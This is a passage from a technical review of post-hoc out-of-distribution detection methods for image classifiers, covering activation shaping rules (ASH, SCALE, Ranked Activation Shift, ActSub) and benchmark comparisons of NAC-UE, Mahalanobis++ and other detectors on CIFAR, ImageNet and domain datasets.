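Related methods decide in advance which parts of the network to use. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) presents DICE, which keeps the last-layer weights that contribute most to the class scores and sets the others to zero. If a neuron has a weight of 0.9 for some class but a typical training activation of only 0.1, it usually adds 0.09 to that class's score, so DICE would probably remove the weight. An OOD image that drives the neuron's activation to 5 then can't add 4.5 to the score. LINe selects important neurons by their Shapley values, according to *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025).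 A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that neuron to every possible set of the others.

### Effects on ID accuracy

Shaping can change the predicted label because the edited activations produce different logits. In tests by Sun and colleagues, ReAct reduced ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. ASH-P and ASH-S both reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 76.0% when they pruned 65% of the activations. Accuracy fell to 75.0% when they pruned 90%, and to 65.0% when they pruned 99%.

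This loss of accuracy is easy to avoid. As Sun and colleagues point out, the classifier can label an image from its original activations once the detector has accepted it. If the edit is in the penultimate layer, only the last layer has to be run again, which takes very little computation. The loss therefore matters only to someone who wants a single set of logits for both detection and classification, as Djurisic and colleagues do.

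SCALE multiplies all activations by the same positive number. Xu and colleagues state that this can't change the predicted label, but it can if the last layer adds constants to the class scores. Suppose the activations contribute 1.0 to one class and 0.8 to another, and the constants are 0 and 0.5. The second class has the higher score, 1.3 to 1.0. If SCALE multiplies the activations by 5, the first class has the higher score, 5.0 to 4.5. Such reversals seem to be rare, since Xu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 76.18% on ImageNet both with and without SCALE.

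Scaling activations in earlier layers is much riskier. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-S in the third block of a ResNet-50, pruning 90% of the activations, accuracy fell to 5%. Accuracy was 75% with ASH-P, which prunes the same way but doesn't scale, so the scaling caused the drop. Later layers have constants and normalization statistics that suit activations of the usual size, so a large change in scale can disrupt all of them.

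### The argument for scaling

Xu and colleagues answered the call for an explanation with an argument that scaling makes ASH work and pruning holds it back. It runs as follows:

1. The penultimate activations of an image are independent draws from a rectified Gaussian, with one mean μ and standard deviation σ for ID images and another pair for OOD images.
2. The ratio μ/σ is higher for ID images.
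3. The largest activations therefore make up a smaller share of the total, Q_p/Q, for ID images. In other words, ID images are flatter.
4. ID images then get a larger factor exp(Q/Q_p), which widens the gap between ID and OOD energy scores. Pruning removes a larger share of the activation from ID images, which narrows the gap.

For example, suppose SCALE computes Q_p from the top 15% of activations. If μ/σ falls from 1 to 0.5, their share of the total rises from 35% to 44% and the scaling factor drops from 16.9 to 9.6.

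The proof that step 3 follows from the two assumptions uses approximations, but they turn out not to matter. Write γ for μ/σ, q for the fraction of activations in the top group, and z for the standard normal value that a fraction q of draws exceed. The exact share is

Q_p/Q = (qγ + φ(z)) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ))

Differentiating shows that the share falls as γ rises whenever the pruning threshold is above zero. If γ is instead lower for ID images, they have the larger share and get the smaller factor, so the argument depends on its two assumptions.

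The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is weak. Xu and colleagues ran chi-square tests on the activations and found average p-values ranging from 0.08 on iNaturalist to 0.30 on ImageNet. They count any value above 0.05 as support. But if the activations were Gaussian, the p-values would spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The lower averages suggest that the activations depart from a Gaussian, especially on OOD images.

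Experiments on pruning also disagree. Xu and colleagues report that pruning alone steadily lowers the AUROC as p increases. They also found that removing the pruning step from ASH-S raised the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 79.6% to 81.4%, with almost no change on the far-OOD sets. But Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning 60% of the activations, without scaling, raised the average AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. Both groups used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but they tested on different OOD sets, which may explain some of the disagreement. Pruning can also remove many small contributions that act mostly as noise, an effect the argument from totals leaves out.

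SCALE worked best with p at about the 85th percentile. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline in performance at higher percentiles partly to a quantity in their proof, C(p) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), which they plot as falling beyond the 95th percentile. This can't be right, because C(p) increases with p over its whole range. Their other explanation, that the ratio becomes noisier, is more convincing, because Q_p sums about 307 of the 2,048 activations at the 85th percentile but only about 102 at the 95th.

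Scaling also changes what the energy score measures. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, in a network without constants, the largest logit makes up a growing share of the energy score as the factor grows. On a ResNet-50, its average share rose from 97.6% to almost 100% for ID images and from 92.3% to 99.9% for OOD images. SCALE's score is therefore close to exp(Q/Q_p) × M, where M is the largest logit before scaling. Taking the logarithm, SCALE ranks images approximately by

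Q/Q_p + log M

In the earlier example, Q/Q_p is 1.67 for the flat input and 1.11 for the peaked one. The peaked input would need a largest logit about 1.7 times the flat input's to get the same score.

### Where the condition fails

Guglielmo and Masana measured μ/σ in the four main OpenOOD setups, all of which use ReLU networks. In three of them, the ratio was lower for ID images than for OOD images, the reverse of the second assumption. The exception is evidently ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, where OOD images have the higher peaks in the sorted activations. In the other three setups, which use a ResNet-18, ID images have the higher peaks. They suggest that the pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

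If the rest of the argument holds, pruning should work better than scaling in those three setups. Their own results, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, only partly agree:

| ID set and network | Energy | ASH-P | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 85.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 81.29% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 90.29% |
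| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 90.42% |

Scaling clearly hurts detection on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, it beats both pruning and the plain energy score even though the condition fails. The condition's failure is therefore a serious problem for the explanation, but it doesn't reliably predict when SCALE will work.

Tuning p might resolve part of this. In the three setups where the condition fails, the top activations held a larger share of the total for ID images at most percentiles, and SCALE's tuned percentile may be one of the exceptions. A difference that changes direction with p would also be evidence against the Gaussian assumption, under which the direction can't change.

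AdaSCALE, an extension that Guglielmo and Masana describe, sets the percentile separately for each image. It alters the image slightly and measures how much the largest activations change. They tend to change more for OOD images, so AdaSCALE uses a smaller scaling factor for those images. This requires an extra backward pass through the network.

### Negative activations

The ratio Q/Q_p has a more basic problem in networks without a ReLU before the last layer, because their penultimate activations can be negative. Eight of ten high-accuracy ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list can have such activations.

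A ReLU leaves no negative activations, so the sum of all activations, Q, can't be smaller than the sum of the largest ones, Q_p, and SCALE's factor exp(Q/Q_p) is at least e, or about 2.7. Without a ReLU, the factor can fall below 1. For example, the activations (4, 1, −2.5, −3) sum to −0.5 and the top half sums to 5, so the ratio is −0.1 and the factor is about 0.90. SCALE then shrinks the activations instead of amplifying them, and the ratio no longer measures how flat they are.

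In vision transformers, the penultimate activations come from layer normalization, which subtracts the average across neurons and then applies a learned weight and offset to each one. Without the weights and offsets, Q would be zero for every image, and every factor would be exp(0), or 1. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the weights and offsets, which have no clear connection to whether an image is familiar.

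Pruning can also fail on transformers. Djurisic and colleagues assumed that penultimate activations are never negative, which would make the smallest values the weakest. In a transformer, a large negative activation can be strong evidence for a class, but pruning by value removes it before weaker positive ones. Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 22% for ASH-P on a vision transformer, far below the 50% expected by chance.

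Kim and colleagues fix the ratio by computing it from absolute values. In the example, these are 4, 1, 2.5 and 3, which sum to 10.5. The two largest sum to 7, so the ratio is 1.5 and the factor is 4.48. On the same type of vision transformer, this change raised SCALE's average AUROC from 68.3% to 81.6%. An earlier fix, which sets negative activations to zero before computing the ratio, reached 78.7%, so the negative values evidently contain useful information.

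The repaired ratio still gives flat inputs higher scores. Kim and colleagues justify this by observing that, in several networks without a ReLU, OOD activations have heavier tails than ID activations on both sides of zero. But the pattern isn't universal. On DeiT3-B, one of their transformers, the new ratio separated ID from OOD images less clearly than the old one, and the average AUROC stayed at 80.5%.

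### Penalizing conflicting evidence

Kim and colleagues also add a term that measures disagreement among the neurons. The largest logit is a sum of products, each a neuron's activation times its weight for the predicted class. Let C_p be the sum of the positive products and C_n the combined size of the negative ones. The anti-coherence is

A = C_n / (C_p + C_n)

It is 0 if every neuron supports the predicted class or is neutral, and it approaches 0.5 if support and opposition nearly cancel. The factor becomes exp(r − λA), where r is the ratio from absolute values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With r = 1.5 and λ = 2, two inputs with the same largest logit get different scores:

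| Products for the predicted class | Largest logit | A | Factor | Scaled logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4.48 | 17.9 |
| (5, 2, −1, −2) | 4 | 0.3 | 2.46 | 9.8 |

Anti-coherence tended to be higher on OOD images in all the networks that Kim and colleagues examined. It resembles the conflicts that neuron activation coverage can detect, but it uses only the sign of a neuron's weight for the predicted class. Coverage compares that weight with the neuron's average weight over all classes. Adding the same number to a neuron's weights for every class can flip their signs without changing the softmax probabilities, so anti-coherence partly depends on an arbitrary offset.

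On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC rose from 86.2% with SCALE to 91.6%, above the 89.6% of the plain energy score. The penalty must account for nearly all of this gain, apart from any difference in tuning, because the ResNet-18 has no negative penultimate activations and taking absolute values changes nothing. Guglielmo and Masana found that SCALE's condition fails in this setup, so the penalty can apparently compensate for an unhelpful ratio. It didn't do so on CIFAR-100, where the method trailed several baselines. Kim and colleagues suspect that the small number of training images per class is responsible.

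### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), removes differences in flatness instead of amplifying them. It works as follows:

1. Sort the penultimate activations of each image in a sample of ID images by size.
2. Average the sorted lists, which gives a reference profile with a typical largest activation, a typical second largest, and so on.
3. For a new image, replace its largest activation with the largest value in the profile, its second largest with the second largest value, and so on. Each neuron keeps its rank.
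4. Compute the energy score from the new activations.

Suppose the profile is (4, 3, 2, 1). An input with activations (8, 0.5, 1, 0) becomes (4, 2, 3, 1), and so does (2, 1, 1.5, 0.9), because its neurons rank in the same order. After the shift, every image has the same set of activation values, and therefore the same total and norm. The score can then depend only on which neurons rank high and how strongly those neurons support the same class.

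RAS has no percentile to tune and makes no assumption about the signs of the activations. The profile needs few images, and they don't have to come from the training set. RAS changed ID accuracy by at most about 0.2 points in the networks tested. Building a separate profile for each ImageNet class brought no improvement.

Guglielmo and Masana also tested versions that only raise activations below the profile or only lower those above it. The table shows the change in average AUROC compared with the plain energy score, in percentage points:

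| ID set | Raise only | Lower only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 |

Raising weak activations helps on average in every setup, so high activations on OOD images can't be the only thing these methods correct. The improvement comes mainly from reducing random variation in the scores. On ImageNet-1K, the gap between the average ID and OOD energy scores shrank from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 for ID images and from 2.5 to 1.9 for OOD images, so the two groups overlapped less.

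On CIFAR-10, discarding the size of the activations makes MNIST digits harder to detect. Before the shift, the digits had an average energy score of 5.4, compared with 9.1 for CIFAR-10 images. RAS raised the digits to 6.4 and lowered the CIFAR-10 images to 8.7, and the AUROC on MNIST fell by two points. The digits seem to be easy to detect partly because they activate the network weakly, and RAS removes that difference.

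The RAS shift can also be applied before computing a distance score. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 79.5%. Normalizing the feature vectors, as Mahalanobis++ does, reduced it to 72.9%, and RAS reduced it to 50.0%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, RAS reduced it only from 49.5% to 48.9%, and normalization raised it to 52.0%. Giving all feature vectors the same norm therefore explains only part of the improvement from RAS, at least on CIFAR-100.

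### Activation subspaces

Zöngür and colleagues address another weakness of shaping rules based on activation size. A change in activations that doesn't affect the logits can still affect which activations are pruned.

In an example with three neurons and two classes, the first class has a weight of 1 for the first neuron, the second class has a weight of 1 for the second neuron, and all other weights are zero. The inputs (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) both have logits of 2 and 1. If a rule keeps only the largest activation, the first input becomes (2, 0, 0), with logits of 2 and 0, and the second becomes (0, 0, 5), with logits of 0 and 0.

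In real networks, the directions that leave every logit unchanged usually mix many neurons. Zöngür and colleagues find these directions, and others with little effect, using a singular value decomposition of the last layer's weights. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions in the feature space, ordered by their influence on the logits. They call the top k directions decisive and the rest insignificant, choosing k so that the training features' components along the two sets of directions have similar average norms.

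In many networks, the direction with the smallest nonzero influence is almost exactly the one that raises all logits equally, a shift that does not change the softmax output.

Their method, ActSub, computes a separate score from each part. For the decisive part, it applies an existing shaping rule and then computes the energy score. For the insignificant part, it computes the average cosine similarity to the most similar images in a random 10% of the training set, then converts this average with −log(1 − similarity). An average similarity of 0.8 gives 1.6, and 0.9 gives 2.3. The final score is the product of the two scores, with one raised to a power that must be tuned on validation data.

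Zöngür and colleagues found that the insignificant part helps mostly with far-OOD images. They argue that training pushes all inputs, including OOD ones, toward the directions that separate the known classes, but has little effect on the insignificant directions. Restricting the shaping to the decisive part helps mostly with near-OOD images. ViM also uses a part of the feature vector that most detectors ignore, but it selects directions in which the training features are small, while ActSub selects those with little influence on the logits.

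ActSub needs training images, unlike ASH and SCALE. Splitting the feature vector can also create negative values in a ReLU network. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from the activations (3, 1) leaves (1, −1). A scaling rule that sums signed activations could then have the same cancellation problem as SCALE on transformers.

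## How the detectors compare on standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared NAC-UE with 21 other post-hoc detectors on the far-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, using OpenOOD's implementations of the other detectors. The table gives AUROCs for NAC-UE and eight of the others. Each CIFAR figure is an average over four OOD sets and three separately trained ResNet-18 networks. Each ImageNet figure is an average over three OOD sets for one trained network, either a ResNet-50 or the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

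| Detector | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE | Coverage | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% | 93.16% |
| ASH | Shaping | 78.49% | 80.58% | 95.74% | 51.55% |
| ReAct | Shaping | 90.42% | 80.39% | 93.67% | 85.69% |
| Softmax probability | Logit | 90.73% | 77.76% | 85.23% | 86.04% |
| Energy | Logit | 91.21% | 79.77% | 89.46% | 78.98% |
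| Mahalanobis | Distance | 89.72% | 69.39% | 74.25% | 92.60% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance | 92.20% | 82.92% | 86.39% | 92.60% |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance | 92.96% | 82.40% | 90.18% | 90.81% |
| ViM | Distance and logit | 93.48% | 81.70% | 92.68% | 92.84% |

NAC-UE leads in three of the four columns. It beats the runner-up by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 points on ImageNet with the transformer. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, it trails ASH by about half a point. The CIFAR-100 lead looks reliable, because NAC-UE's AUROC had a standard deviation of only about half a point across the trained copies. The differences between the top detectors on ImageNet are small, and with only one copy of each network, there is no way to tell whether they would persist after retraining.

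### The claim to beat 21 detectors

As Liu and colleagues say, NAC-UE outperforms all 21 rivals on average on each of the three benchmarks. However, it ranks first in only five of the 14 combinations of network and OOD set that the four columns cover.

Some detectors that beat NAC-UE on one dataset do very badly on others. For example, MDSEns, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers, separates MNIST digits from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 94.9% for NAC-UE. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, MDSEns reaches only 52.5%.

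NAC-UE fails most clearly on Places365 with the CIFAR-100 network, where its AUROC is 73.05%, against 83.40% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Fifteen of the 21 other detectors do better there, including the plain softmax probability (79.2%). On the other three OOD sets, NAC-UE averages 91.6%, 8 points ahead of ViM, the next best.

Liu and colleagues attribute this result to the network's low accuracy too, but the same network does excellently on the other three sets. The content of the images seems a better explanation. Digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures differ from CIFAR photographs in their simplest visual patterns, which early layers respond to, whereas Places365 consists of ordinary photographs. NAC-UE depends heavily on the earlier layers of the CIFAR-100 network, since the last block alone reached only 58%, so it probably has little to distinguish the images by when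 their textures are familiar. On CIFAR-10, where the last block works well by itself, NAC-UE reaches 91.9% on Places365, but that is still only level with nearest neighbours (91.8%).

The published ImageNet ranking averages results from the ResNet-50 and the transformer, giving NAC-UE 94.2%, ViM 92.8% and ASH 73.7%. ASH ranks low only because it is close to chance on the transformer. On the ResNet-50, it does slightly better than NAC-UE except on Textures. On the transformer, NAC-UE has a narrow lead on average because of its Textures result, but ViM and both Mahalanobis scores beat it on iNaturalist and OpenImage-O.

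NAC-UE's average still reflects consistent performance, since the method is within half a point of the best detector on both networks. ViM, the next most consistent, is 3 points behind the best detector on the ResNet-50.

NAC-UE was compared with all 21 other detectors only on the CIFAR benchmarks. On ImageNet, it was compared with 20 on the ResNet-50 and 16 on the transformer, because the ImageNet results omit one detector and have no transformer results for another four.

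Liu and colleagues also tried NAC-UE on ImageNet networks trained with three methods intended to improve OOD detection. Replacing each method's own detection score with NAC-UE raised the AUROC from 83.9% to 93.9%, from 90.0% to 93.3%, and from 85.5% to 94.6%. All three results are below the 95.3% that NAC-UE achieved on an ordinary ResNet-50, so the special training does not seem to have helped NAC-UE.

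Newer detectors have caught up with NAC-UE. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports far-OOD AUROCs of 95.13% on the ResNet-50 and 93.29% on ViT-B/16 for Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the feature vectors before computing the distance. NAC-UE's scores are practically the same, at 95.29% and 93.16%. These figures come from different papers, but they can be compared because the OOD sets are the same and the two papers' results for all eight rivals in the table agree to within about 0.2 points. Yahiaoui and colleagues' weighted bounding-box detector also matches NAC-UE on CIFAR-10 (94.5%) and ImageNet (95.1%), and beats it on CIFAR-100 (88.7%).

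The choice between these detectors may therefore depend on their requirements. Mahalanobis++ has no settings to tune but needs the features and labels of the training set, while NAC-UE has twelve settings but needs only 1,000 unlabelled training images for a ResNet-50.

### Dependence on the network

In Shin and Kim's results, ASH's far-OOD AUROC is 95.74% on the ResNet-50 but only 51.56% and 44.64% on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The plain Mahalanobis score does better on the transformers, with 74.10% on the ResNet-50, 92.65% on ViT-B/16 and 91.51% on Swin-T. A comparison on the ResNet-50 alone would make ASH look like one of the best detectors and Mahalanobis one of the worst, while a comparison on either transformer would suggest the opposite.

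Some distance scores vary less across the three networks. Mahalanobis++ stays between 93.3% and 95.1%, and ViM between 92.6% and 93.3%. Normalization alone adds 21 points to the Mahalanobis result on the ResNet-50.

The tables from Liu and colleagues and from Shin and Kim call the shaping method only "ASH", which has three versions. Their results match ASH-B, which replaces every surviving activation with the same value. Guglielmo and Masana list the versions separately, averaged over all near-OOD and far-OOD sets. They report 88.75% for ASH-B on the ResNet-50 and 52.57% on ViT-B/16, close to Shin and Kim's averages of 88.71% and 52.22%. The other two versions score about 22% on ViT-B/16, so they can't be the source.

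The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that Liu and colleagues compared NAC-UE with ASH-B, the weakest version of ASH on that benchmark. Their figures for ASH average 77.4% over the near and far sets. Guglielmo and Masana measured 77.5% for ASH-B, 82.9% for ASH-S and 89.5% for ASH-P.

Guglielmo and Masana also tested a wider range of ImageNet networks. Their averages mix two near-OOD sets with three far-OOD sets, which lowers most of the figures, so the following AUROCs aren't comparable with the far-OOD results above:

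| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 76.8% | 69.4% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH-P | 85.4% | 63.2% | 31.7% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
| ASH-B | 88.8% | 47.5% | 31.0% | 65.3% | 52.6% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 56.2% | 32.6% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
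| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.6% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

Shaping methods fail on EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional networks, as well as on transformers. ASH and SCALE assume that penultimate activations can't be negative, which is true only of the ResNet-50 among the five networks. Ranked Activation Shift is 4 points behind SCALE on the ResNet-50, but it doesn't fall below 81% on any of the five.

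ASH-P's AUROC of 17% on ConvNeXt-B means that it ranks an OOD image above an ID image 83% of the time. The score still contains information, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 83%, but someone would need OOD images to discover that it was backwards. ASH-B's AUROC on ViT-B/16 is near 50%, so reversing that score wouldn't help.

Kim and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, again averaging over the two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets. Three of the networks (two ResNets and MobileNetV2) have no negative penultimate activations. Averaging their AUROCs separately for the two groups of networks gives:

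| Detector | Three networks without negative activations | Seven networks with negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| Energy | 83.1% | 70.0% |
| ReAct | 86.0% | 80.4% |
| ASH-S | 88.2% | 30.6% |
| SCALE | 89.1% | 63.7% |
| SCALE with absolute values and anti-coherence | 89.5% | 84.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.5% | 86.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| CADRef | 88.6% | 86.5% |

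SCALE and the Mahalanobis score almost swap places between the columns. The energy score also drops by 13 points, so part of the problem with shaping methods is the score they compute after editing the activations.

The softmax probability varies little across the ten networks, staying between 79.0% and 83.8%. Its average of 81.0% is higher than that of both the energy score (73.9%) and SCALE (71.3%). It is a safer choice than either for someone who can't test a detector on their own network.

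CADRef has the highest overall average, 87.1%. It separates the neurons that support the predicted class from those that oppose it, and measures how far each group departs from its average on training images of that class. Kim and colleagues' own method averages 85.8% and needs no training data. They acknowledge that it trails the strongest feature-based detectors on networks with negative activations.

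### When the same test gives different numbers

A detector's score can vary widely between studies that use the same architecture. On a ViT-B/16, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 44.8% for nearest neighbours, but Kim and colleagues measured 84.0%, as did Shin and Kim. Yang and colleagues used a different collection of OOD sets, but this is unlikely to account for the 39-point gap. The weights or the implementation probably differed too, since many groups have trained ViT-B/16 in different ways. Hubness, which Yang and colleagues blame for the failure, may therefore be a problem for particular trained networks rather than for vision transformers in general.

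Even networks trained with the same recipe can give different results. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the energy score's AUROC on MNIST averaged 94.3% over the three such networks that Liu and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Kim and colleagues used one such network, released with OpenOOD, and got 99.4%. This 5-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between the leading detectors, so a CIFAR-10 ranking based on one network is not very reliable.

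FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. Han, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* that OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD images as positive. Kim and colleagues treat ID images as positive instead.

This probably explains a discrepancy in the ResNet-50 results, which are averages over the same five OOD sets:

| Detector | AUROC, Shin and Kim | AUROC, Kim and colleagues | FPR95, Shin and Kim | FPR95, Kim and colleagues |
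|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 81.6% | 81.7% | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.6% | 66.6% | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Energy | 84.0% | 83.7% | 50.5% | 64.9% |

The AUROCs are nearly the same, but the FPR95 values differ by 10 to 14 points. A reader who compared FPR95 across the two papers would see large differences between detectors where there are none. Liu and colleagues define FPR95 with ID as positive, but they ran their experiments in the OpenOOD framework, so their published values may treat OOD as positive instead.

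### Tuning on OOD images

OpenOOD lets researchers tune the settings of ReAct, ASH, SCALE and NAC-UE on its OOD validation images. The softmax probability, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis scores, Ranked Activation Shift and the energy score with its temperature fixed at 1 have no settings that need OOD images.

The number of hyperparameter settings to choose from varies widely between detectors. Kim and colleagues tried three values for ReAct, seven each for ASH-S and SCALE, and 80 combinations for their own method. Liu and colleagues considered three numbers of bins, six values of the count for full coverage, and five or six values of the sigmoid's steepness, which makes at least 90 combinations for each layer. Four layers together have more than 65 million combinations, too many to try all of them.

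The final test uses different images, so a lucky choice on the validation images doesn't directly inflate the published result. The larger effect is that OOD validation images allow a detector to be tuned to each network, which doesn't help a detector without settings. NAC-UE can benefit greatly, since a bad choice of steepness alone can reduce its AUROC almost to chance. Its ranking therefore reflects how well it performs when suitable OOD images are available for tuning. The Mahalanobis and energy results don't depend on having such images.

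Tuning could also favour a detector on the dataset that supplied the OOD validation images. For ImageNet, the 1,763 OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, and the remaining 15,869 images form one of the three far-OOD test sets. NAC-UE shows no obvious benefit from this. OpenImage-O is its weakest far-OOD set on both networks, and it ranks third there on the ResNet-50 and fourth on the transformer.

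The CIFAR benchmarks are a stricter test of whether a detector's settings transfer to other kinds of OOD image, because their OOD validation images show objects, while their OOD test images show digits, textures or scenes. NAC-UE has its largest lead on CIFAR-100, so its settings evidently do transfer, except perhaps to the scenes in Places365.

Searching too narrow a range of hyperparameter values can also hurt a detector. Kim and colleagues tried percentiles from the 65th to the 95th for ASH-S. On all seven networks with negative activations, validation selected one end of this range, usually the 65th, so a better value may lie outside it. On CIFAR-10, both ASH-S and SCALE ended up at the 65th percentile.

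This range excludes the simple option of keeping every activation in the ratio that ASH-S and SCALE use. The scaling factor would then be e for every image, and the result would be close to the plain energy score. On ViT-B/16, the energy score averages 72.1%, against 22.9% for ASH-S. On CIFAR-10, it averages 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for ASH-S and 86.2% for SCALE. ASH-S does perform very poorly on transformers within its usual range of settings, but a user with OOD validation images would notice this and turn the shaping off.

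For Kim and colleagues' own method, validation also selected a value at the edge of the search range, the strongest anti-coherence penalty, on CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. A wider search might therefore have improved its results.

The rule for combining results across networks can change a ranking as much as the settings do. Han and colleagues report each detector's result on the network where it scores highest. Under that rule, ASH would come first on ImageNet among the nine detectors in the opening table, because only its 95.74% on the ResNet-50 would count. When Liu and colleagues average the two networks, ASH comes last of the nine. Neither rule solves the usual practical problem of choosing a detector for one particular network.

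### Tests by other researchers and in other fields

All the NAC-UE results in the opening table come from the researchers who proposed it. The comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues don't include it. Franke and colleagues tested an adapted version, but on regression with tabular data.

Rozumnyi and colleagues independently tested 21 detectors, including NAC, on eight ImageNet image classifiers, ranging from a standard ResNet-50 to large networks pretrained on far more data. On six of the eight, the best detector was Mahalanobis++ or its relative version. The OOD images were the 655 wrongly labelled ones from ImageNet's own validation set. These images closely resemble known classes, so the test can't confirm or refute NAC-UE's far-OOD results.

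Benchmarks from other fields test whether the rankings hold for images unlike those in CIFAR and ImageNet. Han and colleagues built theirs from 92 categories of plankton and particles photographed in Daya Bay, China. The classifier trains on 54 plankton categories that matter for monitoring. Another 26 biological categories serve as near-OOD data. The far-OOD data are 12 categories of clutter, such as bubbles and body fragments, and standard image sets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

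They trained nine architectures, three times each, and tested 22 detectors, but not NAC. ViM was clearly the best, especially on far-OOD images. Each detector was compared using its best network, so this doesn't show that ViM would win on any given architecture. The result fits those on ImageNet, where ViM was strong on far-OOD images with every network Shin and Kim tested.

The ranking was more surprising on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical imaging benchmarks, includes one with images from surgery and endoscopy. On that benchmark's far-OOD sets, MDSEns averaged 93.8% for the area under the precision-recall curve with ID as the positive class, against 23.1% for SCALE, 16.1% for ViM and 14.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score. These figures can't be compared with AUROC, because the value for random guessing equals the share of ID images in the test.

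On CIFAR-10, MDSEns is one of the weakest detectors in Liu and colleagues' comparison, with an average far-OOD AUROC of 73.9%. It does well there only on MNIST, whose images look very different from photographs. Images from different surgical procedures and cameras may also differ in basic ways, such as colour and texture, that early layers detect. If so, combining several layers, as both MDSEns and NAC-UE do, would help much more with surgical images than with everyday photographs. NAC-UE's ranking on photographs therefore may not predict how well it would work in a hospital.

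## Failure on inputs close to the training classes

A detector that reliably flags textures and digits can still miss an unfamiliar animal that looks like a familiar one. Shin and Kim measured how much worse detectors get when the OOD images resemble ImageNet classes. The table compares average AUROCs on the three far-OOD sets with those on the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO:

| Detector | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
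|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 95.74% | 78.17% | 51.56% | 53.21% |
| ReAct | 93.67% | 77.38% | 85.69% | 69.26% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.17% | 76.71% | 92.61% | 79.99% |
| Softmax probability | 85.23% | 76.02% | 86.04% | 73.52% |
| Energy | 89.47% | 75.89% | 78.98% | 62.41% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 95.13% | 74.71% | 93.29% | 79.87% |
| ViM | 92.61% | 72.04% | 92.93% | 77.03% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.30% | 68.56% | 90.71% | 73.93% |
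| Mahalanobis | 74.10% | 55.44% | 92.65% | 79.03% |

On the ResNet-50, the drop ranges from 9 points for the softmax probability to 22 for nearest neighbours. On the transformer, the drop is 12 to 17 points, except for ASH, which already performed close to chance on the far sets.

Most of the progress on far-OOD images doesn't carry over to near-OOD images. With the ResNet-50, ASH beats the softmax probability by 10.5 points on the far sets but by only 2.2 points on the near sets. Five of the eight newer detectors in the table do worse than the softmax probability on the near sets.

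SCALE, which Shin and Kim didn't test, does better. *OpenMIBOOD* reports ImageNet results for it of 77.3% on SSB-hard and 85.4% on NINCO, an average of 81.4%. The two papers report the same result for ReAct on SSB-hard, so their figures should be comparable.

SSB-hard is much harder than NINCO for almost every detector:

| Detector | ResNet-50, SSB-hard | ResNet-50, NINCO | ViT-B/16, SSB-hard | ViT-B/16, NINCO |
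|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 72.89% | 83.45% | 53.90% | 52.51% |
| ReAct | 73.02% | 81.73% | 63.10% | 75.43% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 71.45% | 81.97% | 72.77% | 87.20% |
| Softmax probability | 72.09% | 79.95% | 68.94% | 78.11% |
| Energy | 72.08% | 79.70% | 58.80% | 66.02% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 66.42% | 82.99% | 72.56% | 87.19% |
| Mahalanobis | 48.51% | 62.38% | 71.56% | 86.50% |

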